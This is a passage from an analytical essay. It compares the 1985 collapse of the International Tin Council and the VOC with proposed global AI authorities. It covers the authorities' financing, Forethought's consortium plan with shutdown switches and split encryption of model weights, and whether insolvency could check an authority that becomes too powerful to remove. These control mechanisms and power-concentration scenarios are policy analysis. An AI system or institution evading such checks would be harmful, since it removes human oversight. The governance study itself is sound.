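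Exchange rates added to the risk. The council set its floor in Malaysian ringgit, which moved with the US dollar, but it borrowed and traded in pounds. As the dollar strengthened, the floor rose from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985, and defending it became much more expensive. When the pound recovered that spring, the price of tin in pounds fell, and the banks asked for more security than the council could provide.

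### October 1985

In May 1985 the council's executive chairman warned its members that the council might become insolvent, and that they would then have to cover its remaining debts. In June British officials told the Metal Exchange that Britain was unlikely to guarantee those debts.

Lowering the floor would have reduced the losses. But important decisions needed two-thirds majorities among both the producing and the consuming countries, and Malaysia had enough votes to block the change alone. In September the producing countries agreed to prepare a £60 million rescue. One offered to pay part of its share early, but the money never came, and the banks froze the council's credit. On 24 October the buffer stock manager telephoned the exchange to say he had run out of funds.

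The auditors' report, which leaked in December, showed how much the council owed and how much tin it had tied up.

| Item | Amount on 24 October 1985 |
|---|---|
| Gross liabilities | £897 million |
| Owed to 16 banks and other financial institutions | About a third |
| Owed to metal brokers | About two thirds |
| Tin in the council's own name | 52,540 tonnes |
| Tin it controlled in the names of banks and brokers | 26,845 tonnes |
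| Tin it had agreed to buy later | 63,504 tonnes |

After an adjustment for contracts that already had a price, somebody had to value and probably sell 120,819 tonnes of tin, or eight months of world consumption. If the £897 million was the cost of all this tin, the council needed about £7,400 a tonne to pay everyone. In March 1986 the exchange settled outstanding contracts at £6,250 a tonne, and the market price soon fell below £4,000. The council would have been short by roughly £140 million at £6,250 and £410 million at £4,000. The creditors later claimed £513 million.

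### Why the members let it fail

The banks had expected governments to step in. They first offered the council a year's grace if its members guaranteed its debts, and then a three-year loan of £550 million, again with guarantees. The members rejected the loan in December, partly because they thought accepting it would almost amount to admitting liability.

The banks and brokers then proposed a new company, "Newco", to sell the tin gradually over three years. Governments would contribute £200 million, the brokers £50 million and the banks £20 million. Most members conditionally supported a version of this plan, but Indonesia and Thailand vetoed it on 6 March 1986. Indonesia considered its £15 million share too high for what it would gain. The next day, the British trade minister, Alan Clark, told Parliament that the talks had failed, although Britain had been prepared to accept its share of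 the liabilities (Hansard 1986).

Several of the world's richest countries belonged to the council and could easily have paid, but the members had never agreed on its purpose. Producers wanted it to raise their earnings, several consumers wanted cheaper tin, and Britain had stayed in partly for the sake of its relations with Malaysia. Mallory considers this disagreement the most important cause of the collapse. Political will, one of the five conditions that mattered for the chartered companies, was again the hardest to do without.

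Mallory describes the case as the first in which commercial creditors ended an international organisation's activities. The Tin Council stopped trading as soon as the banks cut off its credit. Its members had given no guarantees, whereas the VOC had been able to continue because Holland guaranteed its new loans.

### Could creditors make the member states pay?

Even suing the council itself was hard, because a British order of 1972 protected it from legal action unless it had waived this immunity or lost an arbitration. Standard Chartered Bank's loan agreement contained a waiver, and some brokers' contracts allowed arbitration. In April 1986 the council settled with three creditors, mainly by handing over tin, and had no free assets left for the rest.

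Other creditors asked the High Court to wind up the council as if it were a company, so that a liquidator could demand contributions from its members. The judge refused because the law on winding up companies did not apply to an international organisation. The VOC's creditors had faced much the same gap in Dutch bankruptcy law two centuries earlier.

The only remaining source of payment was the members, which were 23 states and the European Economic Community. The creditors made four main arguments for requiring the members to pay, and the House of Lords rejected all of them on 26 October 1989.

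| The creditors' argument | Lord Templeman's answer |
|---|---|
| The council was only a name under which the states traded together | The 1972 order gave it the legal capacities of a corporation, so it was a legal person separate from its members |
| Even if it was separate, its members shared liability for its contracts | Only the parties to a contract are liable under it, and the states were not parties |
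| International law makes members liable unless the treaty rules this out | Nobody had produced plausible evidence of such a rule, and British courts could not enforce it anyway |
| The council had acted as the states' agent | The order allowed it to make contracts on its own behalf |

The creditors had earlier come closer to winning in the Court of Appeal, which ruled against them by two to one in *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd. v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988). Lord Justice Kerr found nothing in the treaty to suggest that the states had meant to take on the council's debts. Lord Justice Nourse, dissenting, thought that an organisation's members could be liable for its debts even if it was a separate legal person.

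Templeman also objected on practical grounds that if every member were liable for the whole debt, creditors would sue Britain in its own courts and collect everything there. Britain would then have to recover money from the other members, and no British court could make them pay. The members might also disagree about how to divide the debt. One state might offer an equal share, while another that had supplied 1 per cent of the council's capital might offer only 1 per cent.

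Lord Griffiths accepted the legal reasoning but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He believed the governments should settle the debts in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, but he saw this as a matter for diplomacy, since English law gave the creditors no way to make the governments pay.

One of the brokers also tried to take over any claim the council might have against its members. The attempt failed because such a claim could come only from the tin treaty, which Parliament had never made part of British law. The judges therefore did not decide whether the members owed the council money under the treaty.

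Later legal opinion has mostly supported the states. In 1995 the Institute of International Law, an association of leading scholars, concluded that membership alone does not make a state liable for an organisation's obligations. In 2011 the United Nations' International Law Commission took a similar view of organisations' wrongful acts, except where a state has accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on its responsibility.

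### Settlement and dissolution

The two sides settled in December 1989, two months after the creditors lost in the House of Lords. The members agreed to pay £182.5 million without admitting liability. This was 36 per cent of the £513 million the creditors had claimed, slightly less than Mallory's estimate of about 40 per cent. Britain and Japan made the deal possible by paying more than their proportionate shares. According to Hansard (1990), payment was due on 30 March 1990, and Britain's share would be at most £31.79 million.

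By then the council hardly existed. It had laid off its staff in July 1988, when creditors took the money in its administrative account, and its treaty had expired on 30 June 1989. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes terminating the Headquarters Agreement* (1990) dates its formal dissolution to 31 July 1990, almost five years after it stopped trading.

Other bodies continued some of its work. An association of producing countries set new export quotas from March 1987, and the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development temporarily took over the statistics.

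The collapse put many miners out of work. In 1986, mine closures eliminated 8,500 jobs in Thailand and 5,000 in Malaysia. Bolivia, which was no longer a member, laid off more than 20,000 miners over several years. Some of these mines would have closed anyway, because demand was weak and Bolivia's costs were high. But the fear that creditors would sell the council's enormous stock all at once pushed the price down further.

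The Dutch state wanted the VOC's colonies and trade, and it at least promised to pay the company's creditors in full. The Tin Council had nothing that its members wanted enough to make them pay its debts.

### Bodies that can issue the money they owe

Central banks are much less exposed to insolvency. In the year to June 2022, the Reserve Bank of Australia lost A$36.7 billion, largely because the government bonds it had bought during the pandemic fell in value. The loss left its liabilities A$12.4 billion greater than its assets, and a year later the gap had grown to A$17.7 billion. The bank kept setting interest rates and paying its bills throughout.

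By the definition this account uses for the VOC, the Reserve Bank was insolvent. But its deputy governor, Michele Bullock, pointed out in September 2022 that it could pay its debts as they fell due because it could create money. It owed Australian dollars, and the government also guaranteed its liabilities. The VOC could not pay its debts this way because it could not create the guilders it owed in Amsterdam.

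But a central bank cannot create foreign currency, and people may lose confidence in its money if it creates too much. Amsterdam's Exchange Bank suffered a similar loss of confidence after it lent heavily to the VOC.

### Bodies that live on fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is a United Nations agency that runs international systems for registering patents, trademarks and designs. It takes in roughly 500 million Swiss francs a year, more than 90% from fees, and holds several hundred million in reserve. Most of the fees come from companies and inventors who use a single application to seek patents in many countries.

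Article 57 of the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which governs these applications, requires fees high enough to cover the system's costs in normal circumstances. If a year ends in a deficit, the member states have to contribute. The tin treaty did not require its members to contribute toward the council's trading debts.

WIPO cannot charge whatever it likes, because its member states set the main patent fees and applicants can go directly to national patent offices instead. But it does not have to buy goods and hope their price will rise, so its income is unlikely to collapse as suddenly as the Tin Council's did. If fee income did fall, reserves would give WIPO time to cut costs or persuade its members to raise fees.

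### Bodies that live on members' dues

The United Nations depends on dues that its members often pay late. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres told members that unpaid dues had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, about 42 per cent of that year's regular budget. He warned that cash for the regular budget could run out by July.

When he wrote, the shortage had led to cuts but not to closure. The General Assembly had approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, down from $3.72 billion, and cut almost a fifth of the posts funded by that budget. The organisation's rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit unspent budget money to its members, even when the money was unspent because their dues never arrived.

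Earlier shortages ended in a similar way, and Mallory gives two examples. In 1961, after some members refused to pay for a peacekeeping force, the United Nations covered the gap with $200 million in bonds, half of which the United States bought. In the 1980s, UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, lost 30 per cent of its revenue when the United States and Britain left. It had to restructure but survived.

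Neither body paid for its daily work with bank loans, so no bank could stop that work overnight by refusing to renew them. But a large contributor can weaken a dues-funded body by paying late, without persuading the other members to close it. This gives such contributors some of the power that Holland gained over the VOC through its guarantees.

### How often do international organisations die?

Termination is common, but mostly among smaller organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* finds that 218 of 561 intergovernmental bodies since 1815, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015. An older dataset, cited in *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023), gives a similar rate, with 200 terminations among 534 organisations. Major organisations last much longer, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 that have died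 since 1815.

It is harder to say how often money was the cause. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which combines statistics with historical case studies, finds that external shocks are a leading cause of termination. Such shocks can destroy an organisation's finances, as the fall in the tin price did, so this finding does not show how many organisations ended because of insolvency. If Mallory is right that no commercial creditors had closed an international organisation before 1985, this kind of ending had been extremely rare for at least 170 years.

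According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation is also more likely to die as a larger share of its members leaves. Losing the most powerful member is not necessarily fatal, since organisations tend to survive the departure of a region's dominant state, and many of these states later return. The Tin Council lost both the United States and Bolivia in 1982. Bolivia's departure probably did more direct damage, because the council could no longer restrict the exports of a major producer.

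The council is also an exception to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that organisations with large and varied memberships tend to survive longer. Its 24 members had such different interests that they failed to lower the price floor in time and later could not agree on a rescue.

### Who inherits the assets and the debts?

The founding treaty, or a final agreement among the members, usually determines what happens to a dissolved organisation's property. When the League of Nations closed in 1946, for example, its members transferred its buildings in Geneva to the United Nations.

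The tin treaty dealt with assets much more carefully than with debts. If the agreement ended, the manager was to use the buffer stock to repay loans and then return each member's share of what remained. Members also had to pay more if the council could not meet its obligations to its staff. But the House of Lords found no clause requiring members to pay outside creditors if their claims exceeded the value of the stock.

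Some governments soon made this limit explicit. Mallory reports that the members of the International Rubber Agreement, which also ran a buffer stock, added a clause capping their liability at the amount of their contributions. Templeman advised creditors to ask the members for guarantees or adequate security before doing business with such a body.

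## Could insolvency end a self-financing global AI authority?

Running out of money could close a small international inspectorate, but probably not an authority that builds advanced AI and sells access to it. Such an authority would have more ways to earn money, and governments would have more reason to rescue it or take it over.

As of early December 2026, no international body develops advanced AI or can license or restrict it. People have proposed several such bodies, mostly with little detail about who would pay. The comparisons with the VOC below are inferences, not arguments from supporters or critics of these proposals.

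### The main proposals

The best-known model for a global AI authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not secretly making weapons. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an AI version that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies deploy their models. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he preferred an inspectorate to the alternatives and that the company had to choose within a year which approach to promote, according to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, a report on a Chinese financial news site.

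Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting uranium. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter essay on international AI rules, notes that the IAEA polices scarce materials and state-run plants, while anyone can copy software and send it across a border. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's diplomatic academy, thinks an AI version of the agency is unlikely for a similar reason. Regroup Playbook prefers the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards and leaves national regulators to enforce them. An AI body like that would have far less power to abuse.

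Other proposals would have an international body develop AI itself. About ten years ago, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The institution would merge the leading AI laboratories or pool their work, and supply new models to participating countries.

The most detailed plan is for a consortium with shareholders. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after an international satellite organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Nine founding countries would contribute capital and receive shares.

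| Shareholders | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% together |
| Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves | 10%, reserved for them |
| Other states, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages |

The consortium would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would share the profits among its shareholders. It would also act as a licensing agency, since members would need its approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong.

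*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead to leave AGI development to private corporations that have shareholders from many countries and operate within a government framework for responsible AI. It argues that this would be more practical than an international project, especially if AGI arrives soon.

Governments have taken only small steps towards any of this. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, more than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. According to Regroup Playbook, it urged countries to explore whether they need a new AI institution. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of an October commentary, says that more than 30 leaders endorsed creating an international AI agency. If it is referring to the same declaration, the summary overstates what they backed.

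China has gone further in setting up an organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found its World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). President Xi Jinping described its purpose as collaboration, which is very different from licensing other countries' laboratories. In the United States, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI, due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies have not agreed on whether it should test models itself.

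### Could it become too powerful to remove?

The main worry is about a body that develops AI rather than one that inspects it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. This would require a large "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The project would then have far more capable systems than anyone else, and governments might depend on it for their economies and defence. Forethought takes this possibility seriously but also lists milder outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up.

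Some critics distrust even weaker bodies. In *The UN Wants to Govern AI. It Can Barely Govern Itself*, kolaking argues that governments do not give up surveillance systems once they have built them, and cites the American programmes that Edward Snowden revealed. Those programmes were run by national security agencies. An inspectorate that visits a few dozen companies would collect much less information about ordinary people, although it might be just as hard to close.

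Supporters of an international project reply that the alternatives could concentrate power even more. If the United States built AGI alone, a single government would control it. Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be safer, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. Private competition could also end with one winner. Altman described how the first company whose AI can improve itself could use its wealth to deprive every rival of computing power, an outcome he called obviously bad.

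Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founder a part. If it proves technically possible, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

The draft treaty could let the United States make major decisions alone. These decisions need two thirds of the votes, a threshold meant to prevent that, but companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 per cent, just over two thirds. The main proposal also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders, which would solve the problem, but the draft treaty leaves this rule out. The treaty would have to restore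 the rule or fix the American vote at 52 per cent.

A self-financing authority would be even harder to control, because it would not have to ask anyone for money. Yet some experts want it to be financially independent. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, expects an AI body to make decisions that anger powerful members, especially the United States or China. If those members could withdraw its funding, they could stop it from enforcing the rules against them. He cites the World Health Organization, which gets over 75 per cent of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers believe that it delayed declaring the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's money.

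Both concerns are reasonable. Income that members cannot withdraw protects an inspectorate from the states it inspects, but that protection remains if the inspectorate begins to abuse its power.

### What dues, fees and sales could pay for

Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI body would cost. He puts enforcing standards at $50 million to $500 million a year and joint research at $1 billion to $10 billion.

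Members' dues could easily fund an inspectorate, but a body that depends on dues is not self-financing, and its members can weaken it by paying late.

Compulsory fees could make an inspectorate self-financing, though audit fees alone probably would not. Curl suggests that member states could require about 45 leading AI companies to pay for an audit costing around $200,000. That would raise roughly $9 million a year, less than a fifth of his lowest estimate for enforcement. A levy on revenue would raise far more. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic nearly $17 billion. A 1 per cent levy on these two companies would raise about $270 million a quarter, or more than $1 billion a year, which is twice Curl's highest estimate.

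The way an authority charges fees also affects how it behaves. If it earned money for each licence it granted, it would lose income whenever it refused one. A levy on revenue would have a similar fault, since holding back a profitable model would reduce the authority's budget. A fixed yearly charge for each company would avoid most of this problem.

Developing AI is much more expensive. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. According to unnamed people who know its finances, the company expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, 80 per cent above its February forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It had over $100 billion in cash, so it was in no immediate danger. But Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports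 that in September the company forecast a total outflow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. It would need new investors or lenders to cover that.

Anthropic has come much closer to covering its own costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing costs were $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue, down from 201 per cent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but its operations still brought in about $2.6 billion more cash than they used.

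Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from outside investors through its public share sale and a private placement in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It has also signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. At the maximum, that averages about $81 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. It has to book much of this capacity before it knows how much customers will use. The VOC took a similar risk when it paid for ships and silver long before it could auction the cargo.

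An authority that wanted to lead in AI would therefore need outside capital at first. Curl's $10 billion for joint research is less than OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss. Forethought wants the consortium to fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

The authority might well pay for itself later. Anthropic's computing costs fell sharply as a share of revenue while it was competing with several other laboratories, and a monopoly could charge more and spend less on staying ahead. The danger would be greatest once the authority had its data centres and no longer needed new investors.

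### The five conditions

Five conditions mattered when chartered companies lost power. The table applies them to an AI authority, by source of income. The table counts rivals and anyone else who can cut off that income.

| Condition | Members' dues | Compulsory fees | Sales of AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors it cannot refuse | Few, unless it borrows against pledges | Few, since its costs are low | Many, if it borrows for chips and data centres |
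| Somebody able to cut off its income | Any large member | A state that is home to leading AI companies | Rival developers, or members with shutdown switches |
| A superior authority | Its members together | Its members together | Its members together, but the largest may have a veto |
| Political will to end it | Strongest, because governments pay for it | Weaker, because companies pay | Weakest, because members profit |
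| A capable successor | National regulators | National regulators | Most likely one state or company |

A body that lives on dues or fees needs little credit, but it could still take on creditors by spending future income in advance. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General set out ways to pay for AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries. One was to issue bonds and repay them from donors' future pledges, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The VOC's anticipation money was a similar advance on future income.

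Forethought's consortium would raise its money from shareholders who, like the VOC's, could not demand repayment. Without debts, it could run short of cash but could hardly become insolvent, so creditors would play no part in ending it. This could change if it borrowed to build faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that his company hoped to use debt at some point, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

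Companies would pay the authority's fees only because national laws required them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so the United States could remove most of the authority's income by repealing one law. The authority would therefore depend on a single government, even though it was nominally self-financing.

Sales to customers all over the world would be harder to stop, but competitors can erode them slowly, as they did with Intelsat, Forethought's model. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. Members invested capital, paid for the service they used and received a return. The network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than ten years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). National satellite systems began to compete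 with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also reduced American interest in Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat lost its special position without becoming insolvent. Competition made it less useful to the governments that had created it, and they gave it up. Forethought's AI consortium would be better protected from competition, because its members would ban the most advanced AI training outside it and exclude countries that refused to cooperate from AI trade. Its most likely rival would be a country that did not join, such as China.

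The shutdown switches could cut off the consortium's income within minutes. They would also stop its AI, so founders who could still use them would not need to wait for the consortium to run out of money.

Every chartered company in the comparison had a government above it. A global authority would have only its members above it, and they might be unable to act together. Amending the treaty in Forethought's draft takes two thirds of the votes, and the United States would have enough votes to block any change. Intelsat's first agreement similarly gave the United States a veto by guaranteeing it at least 50.5 per cent of the votes.

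An AI authority would be weaker than the VOC in one respect, because none of these proposals gives it soldiers or territory. Its data centres would stand in countries with their own police and armies. Forethought's proposal would put half of the authority's computing power in the United States, and the American government could physically seize those data centres whatever the treaty said.

Self-financing could weaken the political will to close an authority. Governments that pay dues have a reason to ask each year whether a body is worth the money. If companies pay instead, governments lose that reason, although the companies may object. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have opposed strict AI regulation on the grounds that it would burden new developers and let established companies capture the regulator. If they are right, the largest laboratories might come to defend an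 authority that keeps competitors out. Members of a profitable consortium would have even less reason to close it. The VOC's towns and provinces similarly kept renewing its charter in return for seats on its boards.

National regulators could take over a failed inspectorate's files and staff fairly easily, but an AI project's chips, models and expert developers would be harder to transfer. If Forethought's consortium failed, half of its chips would already be in the United States. Its developers would probably work for an American company, since the plan names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. The United States would still need five other founders to decrypt the models. The draft treaty does not say who should receive any of this if the project ends.

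### How long could it last without enough income?

To illustrate the effect of reserves and fees, suppose an authority has reserves of 20, spends 10 a year and normally earns 12. A dispute with its members then cuts its annual income to 6.

| Case | Income | Costs | Yearly change | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 12 | 10 | +2 | Reserves keep growing |
| Income falls | 6 | 10 | −4 | 5 years |
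| Income falls, but the authority raises its fees by 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Indefinitely |
| Income falls, and it cuts costs to 8 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 10 years |
| Income falls, and it borrows 20 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 10 years, ignoring interest |
| Income falls, but a rule had capped reserves at 5 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 1 year and 3 months |

Whether the authority can close its deficit depends mostly on who sets the fees. To raise an extra 4 from payers who still contribute 6, it has to increase their fees by two thirds. It can do this if it sets the fees itself and the payers have no alternative. If its members set the fees, as they do for international patents, they can refuse the increase and leave the deficit in place.

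Borrowing 20 gives the authority another five years, but it then owes 20 and has nothing left. Lenders would probably agree only if they expected the dispute to end or if a government guaranteed the loan. The authority would have needed ten normal years to save the 20 it held in reserve, so members would have had plenty of time to impose a cap.

The example assumes that costs stay the same. An inspectorate could probably cut them quickly, since most of its spending would be on staff. A developer that had signed long contracts for chips and data centres would run out of money sooner, unless its suppliers agreed to wait for payment.

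### Why insolvency might still be a useful check

Amending a treaty takes a large majority, and a country with enough votes can block it. Insolvency needs no such agreement, because customers, fee payers and lenders can each withhold their money independently. That independence could matter a great deal if the authority had won over the governments that were supposed to supervise it.

Advanced AI also needs constant spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $1.5 billion a month on computing. The VOC's posts could support themselves partly through local taxes and forced deliveries when no silver came from the Netherlands, but a data centre needs a steady supply of electricity, and eventually new chips, from suppliers who expect payment.

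A shortage of money can help outsiders restrain the authority even if it never closes it. In 1790 the VOC's directors had to accept closer supervision because they needed another loan. An AI authority in the same position might have to accept outside inspectors or give up some of its powers.

This argument works best for an authority that already has strong rivals and cautious lenders. It also assumes that the people who stop paying want to restrain the authority. But a government might withhold money because an inspectorate was doing its job well, which is what Curl fears.

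### Why it is a poor safeguard

Insolvency takes time. The VOC's directors stayed in office for fourteen years after the moratorium, and the authority in the example lasts five years on half its normal income. Forethought thinks being able to pause AI development for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion. If events move that fast, a financial crisis several years later would not prevent the damage.

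Governments would also be tempted to rescue the authority, as Holland rescued the VOC. Members of an AI consortium might fear losing both their investment and their access to the most capable models. Private investors can also keep funding an AI developer through heavy losses. OpenAI had to lower its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, but it had raised about $15 billion even though its losses exceeded its revenue. The Tin Council's members let it fail, but they gained much less from cheap or stable tin than governments could gain from AGI.

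An authority close to failure might take more risks. The Tin Council kept buying tin on credit as its finances got worse. A developer short of cash could release a model before testing it properly, sell military services, or sell dangerous capabilities to any government willing to pay. A licensing body could approve applications it would otherwise refuse.

AI companies offer only limited evidence on this point. Altman told his employees that OpenAI could not currently risk giving way to competitors. But Anthropic, according to its prospectus, delayed training a powerful model over security concerns while demand for its products was growing quickly. Anthropic had little trouble raising money, though, so its restraint does not show how a failing organisation would behave.

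A bankrupt authority's powers might also survive it, as the VOC's did on Java. If a single state took over an AI authority's chips, models and developers, the result could be worse than the authority, because the other members would lose their votes and shutdown switches. Very little might change for a country outside the consortium.

AGI itself is the strongest reason to doubt that insolvency could end such an authority. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do nearly any paid work more cheaply than people. An authority that controlled it could earn money in almost every market, through intermediaries if necessary, so a boycott in one market would do little harm. Insolvency would therefore become less likely as the authority became more powerful, while an inspectorate with modest powers would remain easy to bankrupt.

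### Limits that members could set in advance

Members could instead write limits into the founding treaty, while they can still refuse to sign. Four limits would address the weaknesses seen in the VOC's history.

The first is an expiry date. *How to make the future better* recommends making the governance of any major new AI institution explicitly temporary, so that it must win approval again. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim agreement that members must replace within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

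Intelsat shows that planned renegotiation can work. In 1964, the United States accepted that Intelsat's members would later renegotiate the agreement. The United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes, but the new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40 per cent. It also lost control of Intelsat's management, which an American company had held. But AGI might give the United States the means to ignore its allies, which satellites did not.

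The VOC's charter shows that renewal can become routine. Forethought's five-year timetable is also risky because, if AGI causes an intelligence explosion, the consortium could become impossible to challenge in that time. Renegotiating before AGI, or using a series of short terms, would be safer. The treaty should also state what happens if talks fail. If the old terms continue, the country that benefits most from them has a strong incentive to delay.

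Members would have a more frequent check on an AI authority if they voted on its budget. Like the Dutch colonial council after 1798, the authority could hand over its surplus and receive a yearly budget in return. It would still earn its own income but could spend only what members approved.

Curl's objection applies here, because members could use the budget to punish an inspectorate for an unwelcome decision. The treaty could reduce this risk if it had members vote on several years' funding at once and gave no single country a veto. Curl also supports limiting how much of a programme's budget can come from one donor. A similar limit on fees would be hard to apply while most leading AI companies are American.

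Caps on reserves and borrowing would shorten the time an authority could survive without its members' support. In the example, a cap of 5 reduces that time from five years to fifteen months. But caps would also leave an honest authority with less protection against a recession or a hostile member. Someone would also have to enforce them. Amsterdam's Exchange Bank lent the VOC far more than the bank's own limit allowed.

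Any borrowing limit should cover guarantees by individual members. Otherwise a rich member of an AI consortium could gain control, as Holland did with the VOC, by becoming the only government the authority could not risk offending.

Finally, the treaty could name a successor. It could assign inspection work to national regulators, divide the chips among several countries and require the authority to delete models too dangerous to pass on. Deletion would be hard to verify, since anyone with access could have kept a copy. Splitting the encryption keys among the founders would help only if no complete copy existed elsewhere.

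The successor would also need trained staff and working accounts before it took over. A body as disorganised as the Dutch committee that took charge of the Atlantic colonies in 1795 would be dangerous in charge of data centres running advanced AI.
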